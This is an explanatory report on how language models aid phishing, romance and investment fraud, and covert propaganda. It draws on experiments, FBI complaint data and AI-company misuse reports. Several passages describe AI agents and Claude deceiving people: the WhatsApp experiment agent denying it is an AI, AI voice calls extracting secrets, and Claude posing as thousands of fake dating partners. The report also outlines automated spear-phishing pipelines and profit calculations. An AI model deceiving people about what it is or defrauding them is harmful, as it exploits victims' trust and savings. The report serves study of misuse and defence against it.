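# Social engineering and disinformation as language model misuse, and how they compare with biological misuse

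## What are these threats, and what does a language model add to them?

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word, and then trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. People use these models to write, translate and look things up. Some people use them to do harm, and debate about this misuse has centred on fraud, covert propaganda and biological weapons. In fraud and propaganda, the model's text goes to the victim, while in biological misuse it goes to the attacker, who then has to do difficult laboratory work.

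### The terms

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up money, information or access. It includes phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click, pay or disclose something, and spear phishing, which tailors the message to its recipient. It also includes phone calls that imitate a relative's voice to ask for money. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, records cases in which people paid impostors posing as a loved one and executives approved transfers of millions.

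Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is any false content, regardless of intent. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed this claim.

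An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. For example, in 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts, used Facebook to organise protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston. An operation that spreads true statements under a false name still counts.

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to cause harm, and the work of obtaining or making one. A language model can gather and interpret scattered technical information and tailor its advice to the person asking. Bengio and colleagues explain that this could lower the expertise an attacker needs. The attacker would still need equipment and regulated materials and would have to carry out complex laboratory procedures, which some experts think are still large obstacles.

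### Two threat models

A threat model describes who would misuse a system, for what purpose, by what steps, against whom and with what harm. When people leave out any of these, they can easily end up arguing about different threats, since "AI-enabled fraud" might mean a teenager sending a fake invoice or a criminal syndicate with paid staff.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, give enough detail to fill one in for a fraud gang. They interviewed 145 insiders of "romance-baiting" operations, most of them survivors of trafficking, and five victims. The actor is a crime syndicate running a compound in South-East Asia, and its aim is money. Its workers, many of them captives, message strangers, build a friendship or romance over weeks or months, and steer the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. They look for people who have savings, reply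 often and seem lonely. Victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence (the GRU) ran as a front, is a good example of the work of a state propaganda unit. The unit wanted more reputable outlets to carry its claims, so it invented journalists, wrote articles under their names and offered them to sympathetic publications that did not know who was writing. Its targets were the editors and, through them, their readers. The harm is harder to measure than a theft of money. Readers mistake a government's case for independent reporting, and once they learn of such schemes they have some reason to distrust genuine reporting too. The scheme failed when the unit began copying text between its invented journalists' articles and an editor asked questions. A language model can write a new article in seconds,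 so with one the GRU would have had no need to copy.

### Two chains of work

Fraudsters choose targets, research them, make first contact, sustain a conversation, collect payment and launder the money. In romance-baiting the early steps overlap, because the gang writes to many people and researches only those who answer. Workers register social media accounts with purchased identities, at $70 to $100 a profile, and open with a "wrong number" text or a dating profile. Within the first few conversations they must learn the person's name, age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, so the team can decide whether to continue. Weeks of scripted chat follow. Once the victim trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who shows the victim small gains, often allows a real withdrawal, presses for larger sums and finally invents fees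 and account freezes. One trafficked worker had heard that a replica investment site costs a little over $200, including source code.

Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff contacted victims and built their trust. The other 13% handled extraction, laundering, technology and management. So most of the labour in this kind of fraud is writing messages.

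A propaganda campaign starts with choosing a message, followed by writing, creating personas, distribution and audience response. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this sequence to a digital marketing campaign. As in marketing, the copywriting may be the cheap part. Operators also need accounts that survive a platform's checks and a way to get their posts seen.

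| Step | Language work that a model can do | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | | |
| Choosing targets | Sorting replies by apparent wealth and trust | Obtaining numbers, profiles and identities |
| Research | Summarising what a person has posted or said | Getting at private data |
| First contact | Nearly all of it | Accounts to send from |
| Sustained conversation | Nearly all of the text | Video calls, photographs |
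| Payment | Some of the persuasion | The fake platform, and judgement under pressure |
| Laundering | Very little | Moving the money |
| **Propaganda** | | |
| Choosing a message | Suggesting and rewording themes | Deciding what the sponsor wants |
| Writing | Nearly all of it | Review by someone who knows the aim |
| Creating personas | Biographies and a consistent voice | Accounts that platforms do not remove |
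| Distribution | Very little | Reach: followers, channels, friendly outlets |
| Audience response | Replying to comments, summarising reactions | Whether anybody believes it |

A recent case shows how small the model's part can be. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted an invented think tank called the International Burke Institute. They used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts and replies that led readers to the institute's website. The posts typically drew few views. The website contained little AI writing. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI's investigators sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name.

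### What a model might change

The most obvious change is in cost per message. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collected press reports on Russian troll operations, which reportedly paid workers between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and set quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Dividing pay by output gives an average cost of about 44 cents per human-written post. The computing cost of a model-written post came to between 0.06 and 2.4 cents at 2023 prices.

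Few propagandists who care about quality would post drafts unread, so a fairer comparison is with a person who reviews the model's output. If reviewing is *a* times as fast as writing, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable, each post costs (*w*/(*aL*) + *c*)/*p*. Because *c* is tiny, using the model saves money roughly whenever *a* is greater than 1/*p*. For someone who can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one, this means more than a fifth of the drafts must be usable. If half are usable, a post costs about 20 cents instead of 44. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could save up to 70%, but stressed that this covers only writing, which for some operations costs less than maintaining a network of fake accounts. Insiders in the scam compounds said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model.

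Fluency may matter more than price. Investigators have often caught influence operations through a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or identical wording across many accounts, and a model can remove all of these. Scam workers paste rough drafts into ChatGPT and ask it to make them sound like, say, an upper-class professional, or to translate them into Arabic, Cantonese or Portuguese. The promoters of the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. The slips OpenAI found were in material its models had not written, such as an article that referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition" (*svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light").

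Language models could also help tailor disinformation to its readers. A website can already send different readers to different articles, but somebody has to write each version. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that a model could write one for every combination of age, place and politics. They left open whether this would be worthwhile, which depends on how much more persuasive a tailored article is than a good general one. Tailoring has a more direct use in spear phishing, where experimenters have measured its effect on click rates.

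The largest change would be live conversation with no human operator. Gressel and colleagues tested this by having 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners they believed were both people. One was a person, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best models. The agent split its messages into bursts, added typing errors and delays, kept daily summaries to refer back to, and had instructions to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%. The volunteers also reported more trust in the agent.

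The gap is striking, but in a sample of 22 it amounts to about ten people against four. The human partners had six hours of training and were under no pressure to meet a quota, so they were probably worse at the job than a real scam worker. They also recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. The experiment does show that a model could keep up the pretence for a week with people who were not looking for a machine.

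### Uplift, marginal risk and harm

Uplift is the gain in speed, scale or skill that a model gives an actor over what the actor could do without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examine the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor them. For these models, marginal risk is the increase in risk from intentional misuse over closed models or older technology such as web search. The researchers reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biosecurity threats. They found that most of the studies had not measured marginal risk, and they proposed a six-step framework for measuring it.

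A language model can give a scammer large uplift while adding little marginal risk. A scam worker who uses ChatGPT to write flawless Portuguese can do something they couldn't do before. But if the syndicate would otherwise have used a Portuguese speaker, victims in Brazil lose about as much money either way.

There are three separate questions: what a model can do in a test, what people have done with models, and how much harm models have added. For romance-baiting, there is evidence on the first two. The seven-day experiment shows a capability. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT, mostly for polishing, translating and drafting replies. None described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Nobody knows how much more money victims have lost because scammers use models.

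The evidence on propaganda looks similar. Experiments show that text written by a model can shift people's stated beliefs, and companies have caught propaganda operations using models, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation in the real world is widespread or works better than manipulation by humans. In biology even the tests are indirect, because a realistic experiment could break national law or a weapons treaty. Researchers therefore often measure how much a model helps with a harmless substitute task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

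### The early forecasts

Synthetic propaganda was among the first reasons a developer gave for holding back a language model. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and said the company would release only a much smaller version. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible abuses. Many academic language researchers objected. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was being secretive to get publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues,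 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse by then. People on public forums had discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill and soon lost interest. OpenAI's monitoring could not rule out misuse by states, and the company knew that several governments had experimented with such models.

In May 2021 CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* tested GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme, and did better still with a skilled human editor. The share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The researchers judged that automated campaigns were a "plausibility—but not inevitability", and advised defenders to go after fake accounts instead of trying to work out who or what had written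 a text. In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues, from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, made more specific forecasts. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and favour firms that sell propaganda for hire. They also thought that campaigns would grow and might use chatbots to persuade people one at a time, and that messages would become more persuasive and harder to discover. They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but much less confident about how. Later sections compare these forecasts with experiments and with the operations that investigators have since exposed.

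## Can a language model phish people as well as a human can?

Phishing is the easiest kind of AI-assisted fraud to measure, because researchers can send people harmless emails and count how many click the link. In these tests, tailored emails from language models have clearly beaten generic phishing. It is less clear whether they match emails written by a skilled person. *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that volunteers clicked the links in AI-written and expert-written emails equally often. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found that university staff clicked the links in a human expert's emails more than twice as often as those in a model's.

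### How automated spear phishing works

Both teams automated the same three stages. Software searches the web for public information about the target. A language model condenses the results into a short profile of the target's job and interests. A model then uses the profile to write an email, such as an invitation to a conference in the target's field.

Human attackers can do all of this, but slowly. Heiding and colleagues did it by hand for four targets and spent an average of 23 minutes on research and 10 minutes on writing for each. This is probably one reason tailored phishing has been rare. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate from the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches.

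The first studies showed that models could write such emails, but not that anyone would fall for them. In 2023 Julian Hazell used models to write emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages, for a few cents each, but he never sent them. In a 2024 study, also led by Heiding, 112 people received phishing emails that were not individually tailored. Up to 44% clicked on emails from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and up to 79% on emails that people had written using known psychological techniques. Other teams sent generic AI-written phishing to thousands of employees at a time, and some found that it worked as well as human-written phishing. According to a review of this work by Czybik and colleagues, nobody had yet measured how well a model's tailored emails worked on a large number of real recipients.

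### A small test in which AI matched the experts

Heiding and colleagues ran their newer experiment in 2024. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", without mentioning phishing. They then divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25:

- One group received a generic email, adapted from real spam, about a research workshop. 12% clicked.
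- Another received an email that the researchers, as human experts, had written themselves. It offered a place on a research project, and 54% clicked.
- A third received emails from a fully automated system, which used GPT-4o to research each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write to them. 54% clicked.
- The last received emails from the same system after a person had checked and sometimes edited them. 56% clicked.

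The human editors changed the text of about half the emails, usually by only a word or two. The system had found accurate and sufficient information about the target in 88% of cases and identified the wrong person in 4%. When the researchers asked people why they had trusted an email, about 40% of those in the AI groups mentioned its personal details, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

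With groups this small, "equally often" is an imprecise finding. The standard error of a 54% click rate among 25 people is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 25), or about 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 34% to 74%. The margin for the difference between two such groups is about 28 points either way, so this experiment could easily have missed a 20-point advantage for either the experts or the AI. The 42-point gap between the AI emails and the generic one, however, is too large to be chance.

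A more basic problem with the comparison is also that the system wrote a different email to each person, while the experts sent one text to their whole group, changing only the name. They chose a cross-disciplinary project to appeal to as many researchers as possible. A formatting mistake then turned a long passage of the email into a link for 11 of the 24 recipients. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference may be due to chance, but it shows how much a few people can change the result.

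Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cite an industry source for the claim that AI-enabled phishing operations achieved click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. These numbers exactly match those of Heiding and colleagues. If they come from that study, a result from about 50 university volunteers is being cited as a statistic about real crime.

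### A large test in which it did not

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of its regular phishing training. Of the university's 7,741 employees, 4,010 had an email address that led to public information about them. The automated system wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of these people. A senior researcher wrote individually to another 100, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else received a generic email, either a standard password-reset message or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

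| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues (about 25 people per group) | Czybik and colleagues (clicks per email delivered) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% (79 of 1,918) |
| Generic, AI-written | Not tested | 3.7% (65 of 1,735) |
| Tailored, AI-written | 54% | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |
| Human expert | 54% (one text for the group) | 24.2% (24 of 99, written individually) |

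The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the tailored AI emails, apparently because it divides the clicks by the 3,310 emails sent, while it uses emails delivered for the other rates. Dividing by emails delivered gives 10.4%.

The human expert's lead is probably real. Even with only 99 emails delivered, the 95% confidence interval for the expert's click rate is about 16% to 33%, well above the AI's. But the expert result comes from one writer, and another might have done better or worse.

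Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by a model almost triples the click rate. This is probably too high, because everyone who received a tailored email had a public profile, unlike most of those who received generic ones, and people with public profiles were also more likely to click on generic emails. As a check, the researchers had sent generic emails to 600 people with public profiles. Of the 264 who received the AI-written version, 18 clicked (6.8%), and of the 283 who received the human-written version, 14 clicked. The click rate for tailored emails was about one and a half times the rate for the AI-written version and roughly double the rate for the human-written one.

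### Why people with the richest profiles clicked less

In Braunschweig, contrary to what one might expect, the model did worst against people with a lot of information about them online. Czybik and colleagues sorted recipients by the length of the profile that the system had compiled. About 12% of those with short or medium profiles clicked on its emails, but only 6.3% of those with long profiles did. Tailoring made little difference for people with long profiles, since 5.6% of similar people clicked on the generic AI email.

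The researchers attribute this to the model's poor handling of long profiles. When it had only a few facts, it used them directly in a short, focused email, but when it had many, it paraphrased, left out specific details and drifted away from the person's interests. To check this, they compared the most frequent words in each profile with those in the matching email. The words overlapped very little in 70% of the emails to people with long profiles, compared with 62% for medium profiles and 65% for short ones.

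These differences seem too small to explain a halving of the click rate. Perhaps people with long profiles are also harder to fool, because they get more unsolicited email or know more about phishing. They clicked on generic emails slightly less often than other people did, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, this could easily be chance.

A survey experiment supports the idea that the quality of details matters more than their quantity. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails drew on four levels of information, from just the workplace up to the name of a colleague and a shared project. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague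 or unsuited to an email made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were phishing, so their answers are better evidence of what makes an email convincing than of how often they would really click. If quality does matter more than quantity, a better model could turn a long profile into an advantage.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences in the participants' preparation and incentives explain why people clicked so much less in Braunschweig, whoever had written the email. The staff there had regular phishing training. A week before the first emails arrived, the university warned them that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers in the other experiment had signed up to receive emails and expected a $5 reward. These differences affect all the click rates in an experiment, so they do little to explain why the human beat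 the AI in one and not in the other.

The choice of models is a better explanation. Heiding and colleagues used two of the best commercial models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to avoid being noticed by an AI company, so they used open-weight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. When they used ChatGPT to profile a few people who had consented, the profiles were better.

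The systems also started with different information. The volunteers had supplied their university and field of study, which helped the software find the right person. The Braunschweig system had only an email address and sometimes mixed up people with similar names. It also faced a stronger human opponent, because the expert there wrote to each person separately.

So the results conflict less than they appear to. A strong model with good information did about as well as experts who wrote one email for everybody, and a weak model with poorer information did worse than an expert who wrote a separate email to each person. Neither experiment compared a strong model with an expert writing individual emails. The best current models are well ahead of all those tested, so they would probably do better than either result suggests.

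Click rates also depend heavily on the email and on who receives it. Carrier Management (2025) reported on a test that Heiding ran with the news agency Reuters on 108 older American volunteers. About 11% clicked on phishing emails written by five chatbots. Four of the nine emails drew no clicks.

### What a click costs

A model may be the better choice for a criminal even if it writes worse emails than an expert, because it is much cheaper. In Braunschweig, the web searches and computing for 4,010 people cost about $120, or 3 cents per person. The human expert needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, or seven minutes each.

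The cost of a click is the cost of an email divided by the share of recipients who click. For the AI, this is $0.03 / 0.10, or about 30 cents. For the human expert, it depends on the wage. At $34.55 an hour, the US average in January 2024, each email costs $4.03 and each click about $17, more than 50 times the AI's cost. At $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use as a global average, a click costs about $1.10, less than four times the AI's cost. The expert would have to work for about 62 cents an hour to match the AI.

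An attacker could also send everyone the same email, which costs almost nothing per copy. For every 100 emails sent to people with public profiles, tailoring cost an extra $3 and produced about 4.5 more clicks. Tailoring is therefore worthwhile if an additional click is worth more than about 67 cents to the attacker.

### Is AI phishing 50 times more profitable?

Heiding and colleagues estimated what a click is worth to an attacker. They assumed that a successful theft brings in $136, a security industry figure. They had no good data on how many clicks lead to a theft, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. These range from 0.6% in real estate to 7.9% in food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. A click is worth about $3.20 at the median rate and 82 cents at the lowest. On these assumptions, the tailoring in Braunschweig would have paid for itself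 in every case.

Their formula for an attacker's hourly profit comes to:

profit per hour = (*m* × *p* × *q* − *C*) / *t* − *w*

Here *m* is the money from a successful theft, *p* is the chance that the recipient clicks, and *q* is the chance that a click leads to a theft. *C* is the cost of sending one email, *t* is the hours of work it takes, and *w* is what the attacker could earn per hour in another job. The researchers allowed one minute of human time for each fully automated email and 30 minutes for each expert one. With the median *q* and a wage of $2.25, the AI attacker makes $98 an hour and the human expert makes $1.20.

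They summarise the advantage of AI as up to 50 times more profit, but the ratio varies widely with the assumptions. It is about 80 in the case just described and 36 with the highest *q*. At American wages, the human expert loses money in every case, so there is no sensible ratio.

Almost all of this advantage comes from speed. The AI attacker sends 60 emails in an hour and the human sends two. Per email, the AI attacker earns about $1.63 and the human about 60 cents, less than a threefold difference. So the large ratios apply only to attackers with thousands of suitable targets, and someone who wants to break into one small company gains much less.

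The figure of half an hour per expert email is also questionable, because the experts in the experiment wrote a single text for 24 people. If that took them half an hour, they spent just over a minute per recipient, about the same as for the AI. Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that this only works when the targets have a lot in common, as university researchers do. That seems right, but many real targets do too, such as the employees of one company or the customers of one bank.

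The profit also depends on the click rate, which the formula sets at the volunteers' 54%. With the 10% from Braunschweig, the AI attacker's profit at the median *q* falls from $98 an hour to about $14, and at American wages it becomes a loss of about $18. The researchers estimate that building the system costs $16,120. At a wage of $2.25, an attacker needs about 9,900 targets to earn this back with a 54% click rate, and about 70,000 with a 10% click rate.

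The researchers acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. The estimate is still good reason to think that automation makes tailored phishing more profitable, but the figure of 50 should not be taken literally.

### What clicks leave out

None of these experiments followed people after they clicked a link. If the link leads to a fake login page, the attacker may need only a password. But in many scams the attacker has to talk the victim into paying, which takes time.

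In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune saves scammers time by putting off everyone except the most gullible. Sending a million emails takes little effort, but a scammer has limited time to answer replies, and most people who reply will become suspicious or give up before they pay. A more believable email would attract more replies, mostly from people who will never pay.

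Suppose that each victim pays $2,000, and that a scammer can choose between a crude email and a polished one. The numbers here are invented:

| | Crude email | Polished email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply and pay | 10 | 15 |
| People who reply but never pay | 100 | 3,000 |
| Profit if each wasted conversation costs $20 | $18,000 | −$30,000 |
| Profit if each wasted conversation costs $1 | $19,900 | $27,000 |

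The polished email finds more victims, but it is a very bad choice when people have to handle the conversations. It is the better choice when conversations cost little money. So a model that only writes better opening emails may be of little use to this kind of scammer, but one that can also handle the replies makes it worthwhile to pursue people whom scammers would once have ignored.

The romance-baiting gangs described earlier behave much as Herley's argument predicts. According to Gressel and colleagues, the gangs' workers drop unpromising targets early, including people who keep expressing doubts, and save their effort for the rest.

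### Automated conversations

Experiments suggest that language models can already do much of the talking in a phishing attack. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested phishing by phone, called voice phishing or "vishing", in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They paid 240 people to play a company secretary and gave them fictitious confidential information, such as a password. Each person received three calls from an AI system built on GPT-4 Turbo, one of which tried to extract a secret. That call succeeded with 52% of the participants.

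Warnings reduced the number of people who gave the secret away but did not stop everyone. Of the participants told only to behave professionally, 77% gave it away, compared with 33% of those told that the company had been a victim of such calls and that they were responsible for protecting its information. Each success cost the researchers between $0.50 and $1.16. Real employees might be more careful, since the participants had nothing to lose and were playing a role in which they were supposed to be helpful. The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether the AI was better or worse than a person.

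People are also bad at recognising an artificial voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners heard recordings of scam calls and judged whether each speaker was a human or an AI. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many took breathing and hesitation as signs of a human, and a flat, flawless delivery as a sign of a machine. These clues misled them because AI voices can include hesitations and some people speak in a monotone.

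The best evidence on longer relationships is the week-long WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which more people agreed to install an app when the AI partner suggested it than when the human partner did. The volunteers sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. The AI sometimes forgot a person's name or introduced itself twice, but people readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". One volunteer asked the AI partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects.

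However, the volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day talking to each partner. Real targets can stop replying at any time, and many do so early on, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many strangers an AI could draw into a conversation. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

The gangs have been slower to automate than these results might suggest. Gressel and colleagues heard of small trials in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once, but the gangs still used senior specialists for the final stage, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Forced labour was cheap, which slowed automation in the earlier stages. The researchers expect the gangs to automate more as models become cheaper and police raids make it riskier to keep hundreds of workers in one place.

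## How much real fraud now involves AI?

In 2025 the FBI counted for the first time how many of the online crime complaints it received mentioned artificial intelligence. There were 22,364, about 2.2% of the total, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4.3% of all reported losses. Scammers probably use AI in a much larger share of frauds, because victims can rarely tell when it is used. But nobody knows how much of the money scammers would have stolen without AI.

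### What the FBI counted

The figures come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public can report online crime. In 2025 IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of those losses, and for most of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
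|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (such as fake payment requests from a boss) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance scams and similar frauds | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

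The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative, because most of the difference comes from investment fraud, which made up at least 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Investment fraud victims lose far more than other victims whether or not they mention AI. The breakdown by crime is also incomplete, as its entries add up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints and $799 million of the losses.

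### What the count misses

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI, so the count depends on victims noticing both the fraud and the AI. According to the trade news site PPC Land, an FBI programme that warns victims of cryptocurrency investment scams contacted 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Victims who find out later still have little reason to suspect a language model, since a well-translated message looks like one from a fluent speaker.

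The true share of fraud losses involving AI could plausibly be several times the official one. The FBI puts losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion and attributes much of it to gangs like those whose workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day. If all cryptocurrency investment scammers worked this way, AI would be involved in about a third of all losses reported to the FBI. Interviews with 34 scam compound insiders can't establish that, and in many cases AI would only have translated a few messages.

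Many victims also never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the group's estimates for 2025 as $148.2 billion in total losses and $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both are about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so the group seems to have applied the same multiplier to each. If so, its AI estimate is no more reliable than the FBI's label and is not separate evidence.

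The label can also include fraud that didn't involve AI. Someone who loses money to a fake company that promised to trade cryptocurrency with AI may well mention AI in the complaint, even if the scammers never used it, as may someone who wrongly guesses that a scammer was a chatbot. The FBI does not estimate how many complaints are mislabeled in this way. They are probably fewer than the AI cases the label misses, but they could matter for investment fraud, where "AI trading" is an obvious sales pitch.

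The count is also a poor guide to other parts of the world, because it covers only complaints to an American agency.

### Why involvement is not the same as harm

Even a perfect count of fraud involving AI would not measure how much harm AI has added. If a gang uses a model to translate its messages, everything the victim loses counts as AI-related, even if the gang would otherwise have hired a translator. Complaints contain no evidence of what would have happened without the model.

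Losses reported to the FBI grew more slowly in percentage terms after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. In dollars, the increases of the last two years were the largest, at more than $4 billion each. One would expect faster percentage growth if AI had caused a sudden surge in fraud, but AI could still have had a large effect. Cryptocurrency prices, policing and people's willingness to report losses also changed over this period, and growth might have slowed more without AI.

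### What the models did in two scams from Cambodia

AI companies have a view of fraud that victims lack, because they can see what scammers ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two operations that very likely originated in Cambodia. The company calls the first "Date Bait". It targeted young men in Indonesia and worked as follows:

1. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for an invented dating and escort service, "Klub Romantis". They paid social media platforms to show these to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
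2. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.
3. On Telegram, a mixture of automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT continued the flirtation and offered him access to fake dating platforms.
4. A worker posing as a "mentor" took over. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the man to complete "tasks" that required ever larger payments, such as a hotel deposit.
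5. Finally, the scammers invented fees to extract one last large sum, which they called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or roughly $1,200 (OpenAI's conversion to $12,000 seems to have a zero too many). Once a victim had paid all he could, they blocked him.

The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports listing how much the gang hoped to take from each victim. Their messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. The investigators thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded.

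The second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to scams. The scammers invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the money. They used ChatGPT to write some of their advertisements and to make fake lawyer registration records and a fake New York bar association card. Most often they used it to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. The scammers themselves ran the websites and messaging accounts and demanded deposits or a 15% "service fee".

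One of their websites imitated IC3, and its complaint button led to the scammers' Telegram account. Some victims who thought they were reporting a fraud to the FBI may have been talking to the scammers. According to PPC Land, losses to recovery scams of all kinds reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $1.4 billion.

### From a writing assistant to thousands of fake partners

Other scammers buy access to models through a service made for them. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams, with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). One user asked it for a compliment to send to a potential victim. It could also improve profile pictures and write for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Users still had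 to find the victims and get money from them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later, much more extensive case, in which a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people on these apps and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio instructed Claude never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.

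About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow, mainly to convince suspicious users that the apps were genuine. Even these people wrote little themselves, because a weaker model suggested three replies and they tapped one. The software also faked likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

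Unlike the scam compounds, this studio could leave most conversations to a model, partly because it charged users to send messages beyond a quota. It had to keep users talking, which models do well and cheaply, but it didn't have to persuade them to hand over their savings.

Anthropic does not estimate how much users lost. It describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary scammers do. But they show that one business could use a model to deceive people on a scale that would otherwise have required a large staff.

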